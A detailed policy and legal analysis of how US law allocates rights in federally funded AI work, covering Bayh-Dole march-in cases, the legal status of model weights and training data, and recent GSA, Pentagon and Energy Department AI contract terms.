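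No agency has ever completed a march-in. Outsiders have filed about a dozen petitions since 1980, and agencies have refused all of them, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most petitions concerned the price of drugs or other medical technology.

The earliest, in 1997, came from CellPro, which sold a device for separating stem cells from other bone marrow cells. Courts had found that CellPro infringed Johns Hopkins University patents that came from federally funded research. CellPro argued that patients would suffer if its device left the market, because Baxter, the company with rights to the patents, did not yet have US approval for a competing device. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) refused because Baxter was seeking approval and the patent holders had agreed that CellPro's device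 could remain available in the meantime.

In December 2003 Abbott raised the US price of Norvir, an HIV drug it had developed partly with an NIH grant, by about 400%. A nonprofit called Essential Inventions petitioned NIH over the increase, asking it to license other manufacturers. NIH refused in 2004 because the drug was already on sale and widely prescribed, and said that drug prices were a matter for Congress. It rejected a second petition in 2013 on similar grounds.

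Between 2016 and 2021, patients and campaigners filed several petitions over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came out of federally funded research at the University of California. The drug could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, last refused in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given how long the procedure takes and how little time was left on the patents, which were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027.

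The Xtandi refusal shows a practical weakness in the march-in power. If the government can decline to start the procedure because it is slow, an owner faces little risk of march-in during the last years of a patent. An AI training method could become obsolete before the procedure ends.

### The 2023 proposal on price

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance on when to march in. The draft would have let agencies consider price under the practical-application and health-or-safety grounds. For the health-or-safety ground, the price would have had to be "extreme and unjustified". The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and agencies would have been free to ignore the guidance.

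NIST received more than 51,000 comments, and GAO counted about 91% of them in favour. But 98% of the comments repeated one of nine templates, so the level of support is little indication of the quality of the arguments. All 52 universities that commented were opposed, as were some officials in the agencies that had helped write the draft. By December 2025 NIST had not finished the guidance or set a date for finishing it, because the agencies disagreed and the administration had changed. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Trump administration had not withdrawn it either.

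### Commerce's action against Harvard

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard that his department was reviewing its federally funded patents and starting the march-in process. The administration was already in a wider dispute with Harvard and had frozen its federal research money. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* lists three alleged failures: to disclose inventions and elect title on time, to give preference to US industry, and to take effective steps towards practical application.

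The letter combined two different powers. If Harvard had missed a deadline to disclose an invention or elect title, the government could claim title to that invention. If Harvard had failed to meet the requirements on US manufacturing or practical application, the government could only march in, which would leave Harvard as the owner but require it to license the invention to someone else. A university with careless records could therefore lose a patent outright even if a company had turned the invention into a successful product.

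Lutnick's letter skipped the informal consultation that the march-in procedure requires, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*. A critic quoted by Higher Ed Dive said the letter also lacked specifics. A valid formal notice would have to state facts about particular inventions. The agency that funded each invention would also have to act, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH, not Commerce.

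A letter from Commerce gave Harvard until 5 September 2025 to list its federally funded patents and supply evidence of compliance, according to WSGR's *Department of Commerce Initiates Bayh-Dole Compliance Review* (2025). Harvard called the action retaliation and said it was "fully committed" to complying with the Act (Taipei Times, 2025). In February 2026, six months after the letter, GAO recorded no completed march-in by any agency.

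If the government did act, Harvard could claim compensation for a taking of private property. The law firm MBHB, in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, considers that claim stronger if the government takes title, since Harvard would lose all economic use of the patent. If the government instead forced Harvard to license the patent, a court would weigh Harvard's financial loss, its reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The government's best reply is that Harvard accepted these conditions when it took the funding.

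Lutnick has meanwhile sought a share of the income for the government. In September 2025 he said that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents, and NIST called for research proposals on terms that may require winners to pay it royalties or share revenue. Zhang says this is contrary to Bayh-Dole. By October 2026 others were proposing that the government manage federal research like a venture fund. Allen (2026) called that idea profoundly bad in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*. Joseph Allen worked for Senator Bayh when Congress passed the Act and now runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends it.

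### Should agencies march in more often?

Supporters of wider use of march-in rights argue that taxpayers should not pay for research and then pay a monopoly price for the result. One of them told GAO that Xtandi cost some Americans about $190,000 in 2022, while patients in other rich countries paid between $30,000 and $57,000. Several people on both sides of the debate value the threat of march-in because it encourages owners to bring inventions to market.

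The benefits would probably be small, at least for drugs. An academic study that GAO reviewed found that only 18 of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 had patents that all came from federally funded research. A competitor copying any of the others would also need licenses for patents that march-in rights don't cover.

Opponents argue that investors will avoid federally funded inventions if an agency can later license them to competitors. In comments to NIST on the draft guidance, many universities were particularly concerned about start-ups and small businesses, some of which rely on venture capital to bring new technology to market. The *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024) argues that considering price in march-in decisions contradicts both the text and the purpose of the Act. The text is less clear than that, since "reasonable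 terms" could naturally include price.

Nobody can test the prediction about investors directly, because no agency has marched in. Universities also have a financial interest in their licensing income. Still, the concern is plausible for a technology that needs large private investment after the government's contribution ends. Congress could reduce the uncertainty without repealing the march-in power. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016) suggests defining more precisely when agencies can march in, moving responsibility to another body, or creating a central database of subject inventions.

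### Why march-in would not deliver a model

March-in gives a competitor permission to use an invention, but it does not require the owner to hand over source code, explain how its engineers made the invention work, or supply a copy of anything. A drug maker with a licence can often work from the published patent and the product itself. But a company with a licence to a lab's patented training method would still need its own code, data, chips and staff, and it would have to train its own weights.

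The march-in power also does not cover trade secrets, copyright or know-how. The Act defines an invention as something that is or may be patentable or otherwise protected by patent law, and GAO concludes that price-based march-in requires an unexpired patent. Software is often hard to patent. Since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), US courts have rejected many patents on abstract ideas that a computer merely carries out. Some firms also choose not to patent their most important innovations, because patents expire.

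Even where a lab has patents, a model is likely to depend on many methods, and the lab may have developed most of them without federal money. An agency could force the lab to license one method to a competitor, but the competitor could still be sued over another. So a government that wants to run a model, or have a different company run it, needs a contract that gives it rights to the code and weights and requires the lab to deliver them.

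### Inventions that an AI system conceives

US patent law recognises only human inventors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld the Patent Office's refusal because an inventor must be a natural person.

A person who uses AI can still be an inventor. In November 2025 the Patent Office withdrew its 2024 guidance, which used a test designed for joint inventors to decide whether a human had contributed significantly to the invention. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The joint-inventor test now applies only when more than one person took part.

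Suppose an engineer at a lab under government contract asks a model for a cheaper way to train the next model. If the engineer works out the solution and uses the model only to check calculations, the engineer is the inventor, and the usual government rights apply. If the model produces the whole design and the engineer only runs it, there may be no human inventor and so no valid patent.

The design would then probably not be a subject invention either. The lab would have no duty to disclose it under the Act, and the government would get no patent licence or march-in rights. An agency could argue that the words "may be patentable" cover inventions whose status is uncertain. But after *Stanford v. Roche*, the agency would also have to explain how the lab came to own an invention with no human inventor to assign it.

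The lab could keep the design as a trade secret, and the government would have only data rights in any code and documents the contract covered. A lab that valued secrecy more than a patent would have a reason to credit its model with the idea, to avoid the government's patent rights. An agency can prevent this by requiring the lab to report and license all the project's technical results, whether or not a human conceived them.

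## How does the law classify model weights, training code and know-how?

US data-rights clauses divide a contractor's recorded work into software and technical data. Training code is plainly software. Model weights are harder to classify because they are numbers produced by training, rather than written by a person, and they do nothing until a program uses them. Know-how belongs to neither category until someone records it.

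### Are weights software or data?

DoD's 2026 clause defines a "computer program" as "a set of instructions, rules, or routines" that can make a computer perform a specific operation. A file of weights contains no instructions in the ordinary sense. A separate program, called inference code, has to read the numbers in the file and combine them with the user's input. But many ordinary programs also need other software to run, and the weights affect the output much more than the inference code does, so two models with identical inference code can differ greatly in ability.

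The broader term "computer software" also covers "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced, recreated, or recompiled". If the software is the whole working AI system, the weights fit this description, because nobody can reproduce the system without them. This is probably the best argument for calling weights software, since it does not depend on whether a number can be an instruction.

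Weights also fit the definition of a "computer database", which is "a collection of data recorded in a form" that a computer can process, but so does almost any file. The definitions of database and software exclude each other, so there is no stated rule for which should prevail when something fits both. This problem predates the 2026 rewrite, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) already excluded databases from software.

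The defence clause covers a database only if it is "technical data", meaning "recorded information" that is "of a scientific or technical nature". Weights would probably qualify, since they come from a technical process and control a technical system. A lab could object that a person can learn almost nothing from reading weights, unlike an engineering drawing. If that argument succeeded, weights would be neither software nor technical data, and the clause would give the government no rights in them.

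Lawyers who advise contractors have approached the problem differently. The law firm Bradley, in National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), says the defence categories are difficult to apply to weights and sometimes do not apply at all. The lawyers Evans and Conroy, in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (2024), treat a neural network's learned parameters as part of its software. They warn that updating those parameters under a civilian contract could arguably give the government unlimited rights in the delivered model.

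These are practitioners' opinions, and no published court decision appears to have applied the definitions to weights. A court might well treat weights and inference code as a single piece of software, because neither is useful without the other. The parties can avoid the question by naming the weights in the contract and stating who may do what with them. The Energy Department has similarly written its own definition of AI artifacts.

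### What changes with the answer

The table assumes a defence procurement contract and a lab that paid for all the development itself.

| If the weights are | What sets the government's rights | Narrowest standard licence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial software | The main defence clause | Restricted rights |
| Commercial software | The vendor's licence | None |
| Technical data | The main defence clause, or a separate clause for commercial products | Limited rights, or a similar licence for commercial products |
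| Neither | Any terms the parties negotiate | None |

A frontier model runs across many processors and serves many users, so the one-computer limit would make restricted rights nearly useless to an agency. Under limited rights, an agency could run the weights on any number of its own machines, but it would usually need the lab's written permission to give the weights to a private cloud company.

A lab has a stronger reason to avoid the technical-data label. Because a model can't run without its weights, an agency could claim unlimited rights in them under the exception for operating data. It could then publish the weights even if the lab had developed them with its own money. Evans and Conroy warn of a similar risk for datasets, because DoD has historically taken a very broad view of what operation and maintenance require. But a court might hesitate to apply an exception that mostly concerns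 manuals and repair instructions to the product itself.

Whether weights count as software or technical data could also determine whether an agency that pays to adapt a commercial model gets substantial rights or none. If the model is commercial software and the changes are minor, the government gets no automatic rights in those changes. Minor changes include modifications of a type that vendors customarily provide in the marketplace. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's examples, may qualify because many AI companies sell it. If the weights are technical data, however, the main defence clause covers any part of a commercial product that the government helped to fund.

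Neither label requires a lab to hand over the material needed to rebuild a model. With ordinary software, programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into object code, the version a machine runs. An agency that wants to maintain the program asks for the source code. Weights have no separate source and object versions. Engineers can run a file of weights and change it through further training, but they cannot read it like source code. To rebuild the model from the beginning, they would need the training code, data and settings.

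An order for a model's "software" could therefore lead to a dispute. The agency could argue that the order covers the training code, as material that enables someone to recreate the software. The lab could reply that the agency had ordered only a working model. The government-contracts lawyer David Bodner, in *The Agile Contractor Guide To DoD Data Rights*, warns that a phrase such as "deliver developed software" does not specify the version, the format, or whether to deliver source or object code. A contract for a model should list the weights, inference code and training materials separately. It should also specify which copy of the weights the agency will receive, because labs often run compressed copies that are cheaper to use but less suitable for further training.

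An agency buying a commercial model has less power to demand such material. DoD tells officials not to require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, except documentation of changes made at government expense.

### Does anyone hold copyright in weights?

US copyright law requires a human author. The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture that Stephen Thaler said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. In January 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court not to take the case, according to Reed Smith, and on 2 March the court declined to hear it, according to the Garrett Ham Blog.

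Thaler also argued that he owned the picture under the work-for-hire rule, which makes an employer the owner of what its staff create in their jobs. The appeals court rejected this because the rule requires a human author. A lab therefore cannot claim copyright in weights merely because it employed the engineers and owned the computers. But the case does not settle whether weights have a human author, because Thaler said no human had created the picture, whereas a lab would cite the work of hundreds of people.

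The Copyright Office considered partial human contributions in a January 2025 report. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* describes its approach as dependent on the facts of each work. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output of current systems, according to Akin's *US Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of AI Report*. People can own their own writing or drawing where it remains perceptible in the output, and their creative selection, arrangement or modification of the material. The report covers AI output such as text and pictures, so it applies to weights only by analogy.

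The analogy mostly weakens a lab's claim to copyright in its weights. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and no engineer chooses or could predict the final value of any of them. If a person who writes a detailed prompt has too little control over one picture to be its author, an engineer who sets the speed of training seems to have even less control over the weights. The cost of training does not help the lab's claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not make its listings original enough for copyright.

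The lab would reply that people shape the result when they choose the data, design the network, write instructions for the human raters and decide when to stop training. A photographer can own the copyright in a picture because of similar choices about subject and lighting, even though the camera records the image automatically. This argument is strongest for the selection of training data, but there it may prove only that the lab owns copyright in the dataset. The lab would still have to show that its creative choices remain in the weights. Many of those choices are also meant to improve the model's performance, and copyright does not protect methods for doing that.

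A lab could also compare training to compiling. Object code has copyright protection even though a machine produces it, because it carries over what the programmer wrote. The comparison is weak because most of what goes into training is other people's writing.

The case against copyright in weights looks stronger, but the question remains open. Another appeals court could face it if a lab sued someone for copying its model. The Copyright Office saw no case for creating a new kind of right in AI-generated content, a right that would have been another way to protect weights.

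Model weights may not be protected by copyright, so a government that pays a lab to assign the copyright in them may receive nothing. A contract meant to transfer control should therefore also transfer the trade secrets, require delivery of the files, and specify whether the lab may keep and use its own copies. Ordinary data rights are less vulnerable to this problem because the lab agrees in the contract that the government may use and copy the weights, and that promise binds the lab whether or not copyright exists.

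### Other people's work inside the weights

Weights may contain material that belongs to people outside the lab, because a model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them nearly word for word. The Copyright Office's pre-publication report on AI training says that weights containing substantial protected expression are among the copies that raise copyright questions, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. An author could therefore have a copyright claim over part of a model even if the lab has none.

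DoD's clause bars a contractor from including someone else's copyrighted material in a delivery unless it has obtained a suitable licence for the government or the contracting officer has approved in writing. That rule is manageable when a drawing or code library has one known owner. But a lab that trained on millions of web pages may have relied on fair use, which permits some copying without permission, and would then have no licences to pass on.

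A lab cannot grant rights it does not have, however broad the licence it signs. An agency can negotiate an indemnity, which is a promise by the lab to cover the cost of claims by the owners of those rights. DoD already recommends an indemnity when the government acquires existing films, recordings or similar works whose content it did not control.

### Why labs rely on secrecy

Trade secret law does not require an author, so it does not matter that a machine calculated the weights. It also suits the way most frontier labs do business, because customers send questions to the lab's servers and receive answers but never get a copy of the weights.

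Giving a copy to the government does not necessarily end this protection. DoD's standard confidentiality agreement requires outside recipients of labelled material to destroy their copies within 30 days of a stated date, and lets the contractor sue them directly for breach. But a contractor that accepts the main defence clause gives up any claim against the government for releases the contract allows, and if an outside recipient misuses labelled material, the contractor may seek compensation only from that recipient. If an agency lawfully gave a lab's weights to a smaller firm, which then leaked them, the lab could sue the firm, but damages would not make the weights secret again, and the firm might not be able to pay.

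The law is less clear when a lab hands over copies informally. Bodner describes software projects in which contractors repeatedly ask users to comment on code that the contract never formally ordered. The contractor may think the code is proprietary while the government believes it paid for unlimited rights. A lab could create the same problem by sending early weights to government testers. Bodner recommends a separate access agreement that states what the users may do. Evans and Conroy write that broad audit rights can also lead to delivery, for instance when inspectors take copies to look for security flaws.

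Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, which permanently ends secrecy for those weights but not for unpublished training code, data or later models. If the company attached conditions, such as a ban on military use, it would have to enforce them through copyright, which may not exist in weights, or through a contract, which binds only those who accepted it.

The government's rights in published weights depend on the same classification. Under DoD's rules for non-commercial work, the government has unlimited rights in anything publicly available, though selling the company or transferring its rights to a new owner does not count as a public release. Bodner says, however, that nearly all open-source software counts as commercial, because anyone can license it. If published weights count as software, the company's licence, including any ban on military use consistent with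 federal procurement law, would govern the government's use of them.

### Training code, data and tests

Training code meets the definition of software, and copyright protects the parts that people write. It may not protect code that an AI model writes without much human control, although people can still own their selection, arrangement and edits of that code. Labs also build on open-source programs, and some open-source licences require anyone who releases a modified version to publish its code. Bodner advises contractors to check for such terms before building on a program.

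A curated training dataset is a database. It can be nearly as useful to a government as source code, because an agency could use it to train a similar model. Evans and Conroy suggest that a collection of benefit claims and decisions might be neither software nor technical data, which would leave DoD without automatic rights in it. By their reading, civilian agencies are in a stronger position because they can obtain the right to use a database internally for any purpose, even if the contractor only used it to do the work. Since a database is not software, a commercial software licence does not reliably protect it. They advise contractors to consider keeping updates to valuable datasets outside the contract.

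The lab may not own much of the content. It may hold copyright in an original selection of articles while the publishers own the articles, and the publishers' licences may forbid the lab from giving the government a copy.

Human feedback data record which of a model's answers people preferred. The government's rights could vary within one file, because ratings of computer code look technical and ratings of a letter's tone do not. If an outside firm supplied the ratings, its agreement with the lab limits what the lab can pass on. Feedback from officials may include government information, and federal guidance bars vendors from using non-public government data to train models for purposes outside the contract, according to the National Law Review.

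Checkpoints fall into whatever legal category the final weights do. But they are separate files, so an order for the finished model would not necessarily include them. A lab that saves a checkpoint on the day it signs a contract has a good record of what it had built before the contract.

An evaluation suite consists of a database of questions and software that runs and scores the tests. If the contract specifically requires the lab to test the model, the government gets unlimited rights in the resulting test data, even if the lab developed the suite privately, but it does not automatically get the same rights in the questions. The government and the lab may both want to keep the questions confidential, because a developer could train a model on published questions and make its scores meaningless.

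Synthetic data are examples that a model generates for training. Copyright probably doesn't protect unedited examples, but it may protect a human's creative selection of them. If the lab used another company's model to generate them, that company's terms of service may restrict how the lab or the government can use them.

### Know-how

Data-rights clauses cover only recorded information. Unlimited rights in every file the lab delivers would not entitle the government to what an engineer knows from experience about rescuing a failing training run. The lab may treat that knowledge as a trade secret and forbid the engineer to disclose it.

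Defence regulations have long treated such knowledge as something to buy separately. DFARS's *Part 227* describes agreements under which an American manufacturer helps a foreign firm or government to make its product. The manufacturer may provide data, "know-how", "trained personnel" and instruction for the recipient's staff, in return for a lump sum, a payment for each item made, or rights to later improvements. If the US government is buying the help, its price negotiators must consider what it has already contributed to developing the product. DoD's 2026 text omits this description, but such agreements remain a useful model for an agency that wants to learn how to operate and improve an AI system.

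An agency can also pay the lab to document its know-how, for example in a log of failed training runs with the engineers' explanations, or a report on why they chose particular settings. These documents would be technical data, and the government would have unlimited rights in them if the contract specifically required the study or analysis. A lab would therefore want to negotiate the scope of such reports.

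A privately developed training procedure would have more protection if the lab delivered it as an existing document. Such step-by-step instructions resemble what DoD calls "detailed manufacturing or process data", which the unlimited-rights exception for operating data does not cover. If the government had limited rights, it also could not use the exception for sharing information with foreign governments, so a partner in an international project would need the lab's permission to receive the procedure.

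Written instructions rarely capture everything an experienced team knows. A contract can require the lab to train government engineers, let them work beside its own staff during a training run, and answer questions for a fixed period after delivery. It can also name key people and require the agency's approval before the lab moves them to other work. These terms bind the company, but its engineers can still resign.

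## What do recent government AI agreements say about ownership?

Under most government AI agreements, the government buys access to a model that already exists. The lab or a cloud company runs the model, and the government pays to use it but has not paid to develop it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. An agency buying access mainly wants to control its own information and any version of the model that the lab customises for it. A government that pays for training has a stronger claim to the model itself. The Energy Department published sample terms for that kind of work in July 2026.

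### Buying access: the first draft of GSA's clause

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, wrote a standard clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001. It published two drafts for comment before the final text took effect on 19 October. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the contractor keep the underlying AI system and its base models. The government would own "Government Data", which covered whatever officials submitted to the model and whatever it produced in reply, including logs and synthetic data. The government would also own "Custom Developments", meaning changes the contractor made specifically for it under the contract. That definition expressly included models produced by training or fine-tuning.

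Jenner & Block concluded that a model fine-tuned under the contract would belong to the government. That goes further than the defence data-rights clause, which leaves title with the contractor even when the government has unlimited rights. Under the draft, the contractor could use the fine-tuned model only to perform the contract or as a contracting officer allowed in writing, and had to treat it as the government's confidential information.

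Owning a fine-tuned model is less useful than it sounds, because most of its capability comes from the base model. Engineers can fine-tune by adjusting all the weights, which produces a complete new file, or by leaving the weights alone and training a small add-on file called an adapter. The draft excluded background intellectual property from Custom Developments. With an adapter, this means the government owns the adapter and the lab owns the rest. But the adapter does nothing without the base model, which the government was licensed to use only for as long as the contract lasted. With a complete new file, the same weights contain both the lab's earlier work and the government's training, and the draft did not explain how to separate them.

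The government might not have received a copy either. The draft required open formats for Custom Developments and tools for exporting government data, but it did not expressly require the contractor to hand over fine-tuned weights. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete its copies of any Custom Developments unless the government told it otherwise in writing. If an agency forgot to ask for the weights, the contractor could therefore have deleted the only copy of the agency's model.

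The draft also left a gap in the chain of title. Many companies that sell AI services to the government do not own the language model they use. The draft called the company that supplied the model a "Service Provider", which by definition was not a party to the contract. It made the contractor responsible for the Service Provider's compliance and required the contractor to assign certain rights to the government as soon as they arose. *Stanford v. Roche* shows the value of an immediate assignment, but a contractor can assign only rights it has. If a lab fine-tuned its own model for a reseller's government customer, the government would need a separate assignment from the lab.

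The assignment was also worded more narrowly than the ownership terms. It covered rights in Government Data and in improvements or derivative works of that data, but did not mention Custom Developments. It might therefore cover a model trained on an agency's documents, as a derivative work of Government Data, but might not cover one that the lab customised with examples it already had.

There may be no copyright in the model's unedited answers, so the government benefits mostly from the restrictions on the contractor, which could not use the material to train or improve any AI model or to inform its own business decisions. The government also kept ownership of its feedback on the system and of the tests it used to evaluate the model, and it did not have to show the lab those tests.

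However, the draft clause could matter to labs, whose standard terms often forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. The clause gave the government ownership of the answers and prevailed over any conflicting commercial agreement, so an agency could have argued that it was free to train another model on them.

The draft licensed the government to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's discretionary policies, but did not require the contractor to retrain the model or change its weights. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, discussed in the next section, concerns similar limits on use.

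### The June revision and the final text

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, and took comments until 3 August. The March version had applied whenever a contractor provided or used AI in performing a GSA contract. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the new version applied only when a language model processed government data. It excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors.

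The revision limited the government's licence to features and functions "described in and necessary to fulfill this contract", as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026). PilieroMazza called this a significant narrowing of the government's rights. For example, an agency might buy a model to summarise public comments on proposed rules, and another office might then want to use it to screen job applicants. The March licence would have covered any lawful government use. Under the June wording, the agency would probably need to amend the order or place a new one.

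The revision also expressly protected material the contractor already had, under the new term "Background Data" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But GSA kept its claim to customised models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that both drafts gave the government full ownership of its data and of custom developments.

GSA announced the final text on 28 September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts. Like the defence rewrite, it is a class deviation and still has to go through formal rulemaking.

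The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists the main changes to the definitions. Background Data now includes proprietary content, reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the contractor developed independently of it. The government's outputs no longer include underlying Background Data or third-party proprietary data. So if a model quotes a paragraph from a contractor's private engineering manual, the agency doesn't gain ownership of it.

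Wiley does not list custom developments among the changed definitions, and FedScoop reported no change in who owns them. So the rule in both drafts probably still applies: the government owns a model that a contractor fine-tunes specifically for it, and the lab keeps the base model. The wider definition of Background Data may reduce what that ownership covers. If a lab fine-tunes a model on its existing library of expert-written examples, it keeps the library even though the government owns the customised model.

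An agency can avoid relying on these general categories by naming the fine-tuned weights in its order, setting a date and format for delivery, and negotiating a licence to the base model that continues after the contract ends. The March draft expressly let the parties revise its intellectual property terms for an individual order if both agreed.

### Industry's objections and GSA's answers

Companies objected most directly to the ownership terms at a GSA listening session on 14 July. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, participants said the definition of custom development was too broad and could stop integrators from reusing their own tools. Integrators are firms that assemble other companies' products into working systems. An integrator might write a program that connects a language model to one agency's case files, then want to sell most of it to another agency. If the first agency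 owned the program, the integrator would need the agency's permission to sell it.

That is a good objection to government ownership of ordinary connecting software. It is weaker for a model trained on government records, because the model may memorise parts of those records and reveal them to other customers. But the government could prevent that without owning the model, by requiring exclusive use and deletion. Ownership would mainly help an agency that wanted to move the customised model to a new supplier. The agency would also need a copy of the weights and a right to use the base model.

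Participants also argued that government ownership of outputs based on a contractor's background data would discourage investment. GSA largely accepted this point when it excluded that data from the final definition of outputs. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft and the protection of contractors' intellectual property, but asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms further.

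Another objection was that the clause might conflict with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which favours buying commercial products on ordinary commercial terms. The defence rules generally accept a software vendor's customary licence, whereas GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A company selling the same chatbot to both GSA and the Pentagon could therefore start from quite different ownership terms with each.

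Some companies wanted larger changes. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will 2026). Nvidia argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final text moved towards Nvidia's position, as it passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

GSA did not publish a point-by-point reply to the March comments, having said in the notice accompanying the draft that it would consider relevant comments but not respond formally (GSA, 2026). In October a spokesperson said the agency was using feedback to clarify definitions and contractors' obligations and to "improve commercial workability". GSA plans a public comment period when it turns the deviation into a regulation, which would give companies another chance to object.

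Some of the companies' data is hard to assign to either side. A lab needs to record how long requests take and how many computer chips they use, but patterns in those records can reveal what an agency is doing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, suggested a test at the July session, and GSA adopted something close to it. The final clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. The definition includes records that reveal this only in combination, so a lab may have to consider whether a large collection of harmless-looking logs has become sensitive.

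### Federal policy and the Pentagon's agreements

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general policy for civilian AI purchases in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. It directs agencies to settle intellectual property rights and the use of government data in their contracts, with particular care when agency information helps to train or fine-tune a system. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency inputs or the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available models, unless the agency explicitly consents.

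The memorandum also asks agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by including contract terms on knowledge transfer and on moving data and models elsewhere. But it does not give the government title to customised models, a term that GSA chose to add. The memorandum exempts AI used in national security systems, so it does not cover many of the uses the Pentagon would have for a frontier model.

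In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It described OpenAI's as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, under which the company would develop frontier AI capabilities for combat and administrative work. The public announcements gave the purpose and maximum value of the awards but no intellectual property terms.

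Those missing terms matter because OpenAI's agreement is an "other transaction," which carries no standard data rights. If a lab spent $100 million of public money adapting a model and the agreement reserved no rights, the Pentagon could have to buy access to the result on the lab's commercial terms. The Pentagon may well have negotiated something better, but the size of the award does not show whether it did.

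### Paying for development: the Genesis Mission agreements

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission pays companies and research institutions to develop AI models and tools for science, often together with the department's national laboratories. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 required the department to set clear policies on the ownership and licensing of the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the terms the department proposed for one round of awards.

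Each award combines a main agreement, a schedule of milestones, one of two patent appendices and one of two data-rights appendices. The parties then fill in the blanks and negotiate the details. Because the awards are other transactions, Bayh-Dole duties apply only if the patent appendix includes them. One patent appendix is labelled "401.14", the number of the standard Bayh-Dole clause in federal regulations, and the other is a simplified version.

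The main agreement requires the award recipient to disclose every subject invention and sign a certification before each payment. This would give a research team a more immediate reason to keep its records in order than Campbell Plastics had under the ordinary patent rules.

The agreements define "AI Artifacts" to include model weights, so the parties can set rights to weights directly without resolving whether they are software or technical data. The definition does not settle which weights the government has paid for. A company that brings a base model and fine-tunes it for fusion research still has to separate its background property from the new work, or agree on what happens if it can't.

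The parties choose between two data-rights appendices, "Open" and "Proprietary". If the terms let a company protect its results, the protection lasts for a limited period, after which the government gets unlimited rights. Government-purpose rights in defence contracts work on the same principle.

That bargain may suit labs better than governments. Models become outdated quickly, so a few years of protection could cover most of a model's commercial life, and the weights might be much less valuable by the time the government gained unlimited rights. Training records and datasets could stay useful for longer, so an agency has a reason to include them in its list of required results.

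Unlimited rights could also start too early for security, because the government could then publish the weights of a model that could still help people carry out cyberattacks. It would not have to publish them, but a company that wanted a firm promise of secrecy after the protected period would need to negotiate one.

The main agreement also has an unusually broad intellectual property warranty. The recipient must confirm that, as far as it can tell from a reasonable check, none of the data or AI artifacts used in the work infringes anyone else's rights. It must also have the rights to authorise every use the agreement requires. Because the warranty extends to anything "used" in the work, it appears to cover a base model that the recipient never hands over. That promise is difficult to make for a model trained on millions of web pages, but limiting it to what the recipient knows after a reasonable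 check makes it much less risky than an absolute guarantee.

If parts of the agreement conflict, the main articles prevail, followed by the milestone schedule, then the data-rights appendix, and last the patent appendix. A company that negotiated generous data rights should therefore check that no milestone requires it to deliver or publish the same material. The sample also mistakenly lists both the reporting instructions and the data-rights appendix as third in priority. That could matter if a reporting instruction required the company to submit something that the data-rights appendix allowed it to withhold.

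#### Who owns the shared results?

The main agreement leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate project agreement, which the collaborators negotiate among themselves. The project agreement may include a data use agreement and an "AI Bridge" agreement for work with the department's laboratories, and the department provides samples of both.

This arrangement separates the government's rights from ownership of the model. Suppose a company supplies a base model, a national laboratory supplies data from fusion experiments, and the two train a new model together. The data-rights appendix determines what the Energy Department may do with the result. The project agreement determines whether the company or the laboratory owns the new weights, or whether each owns part of the project's output. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, so anything assigned to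 a laboratory does not necessarily belong to the federal government.

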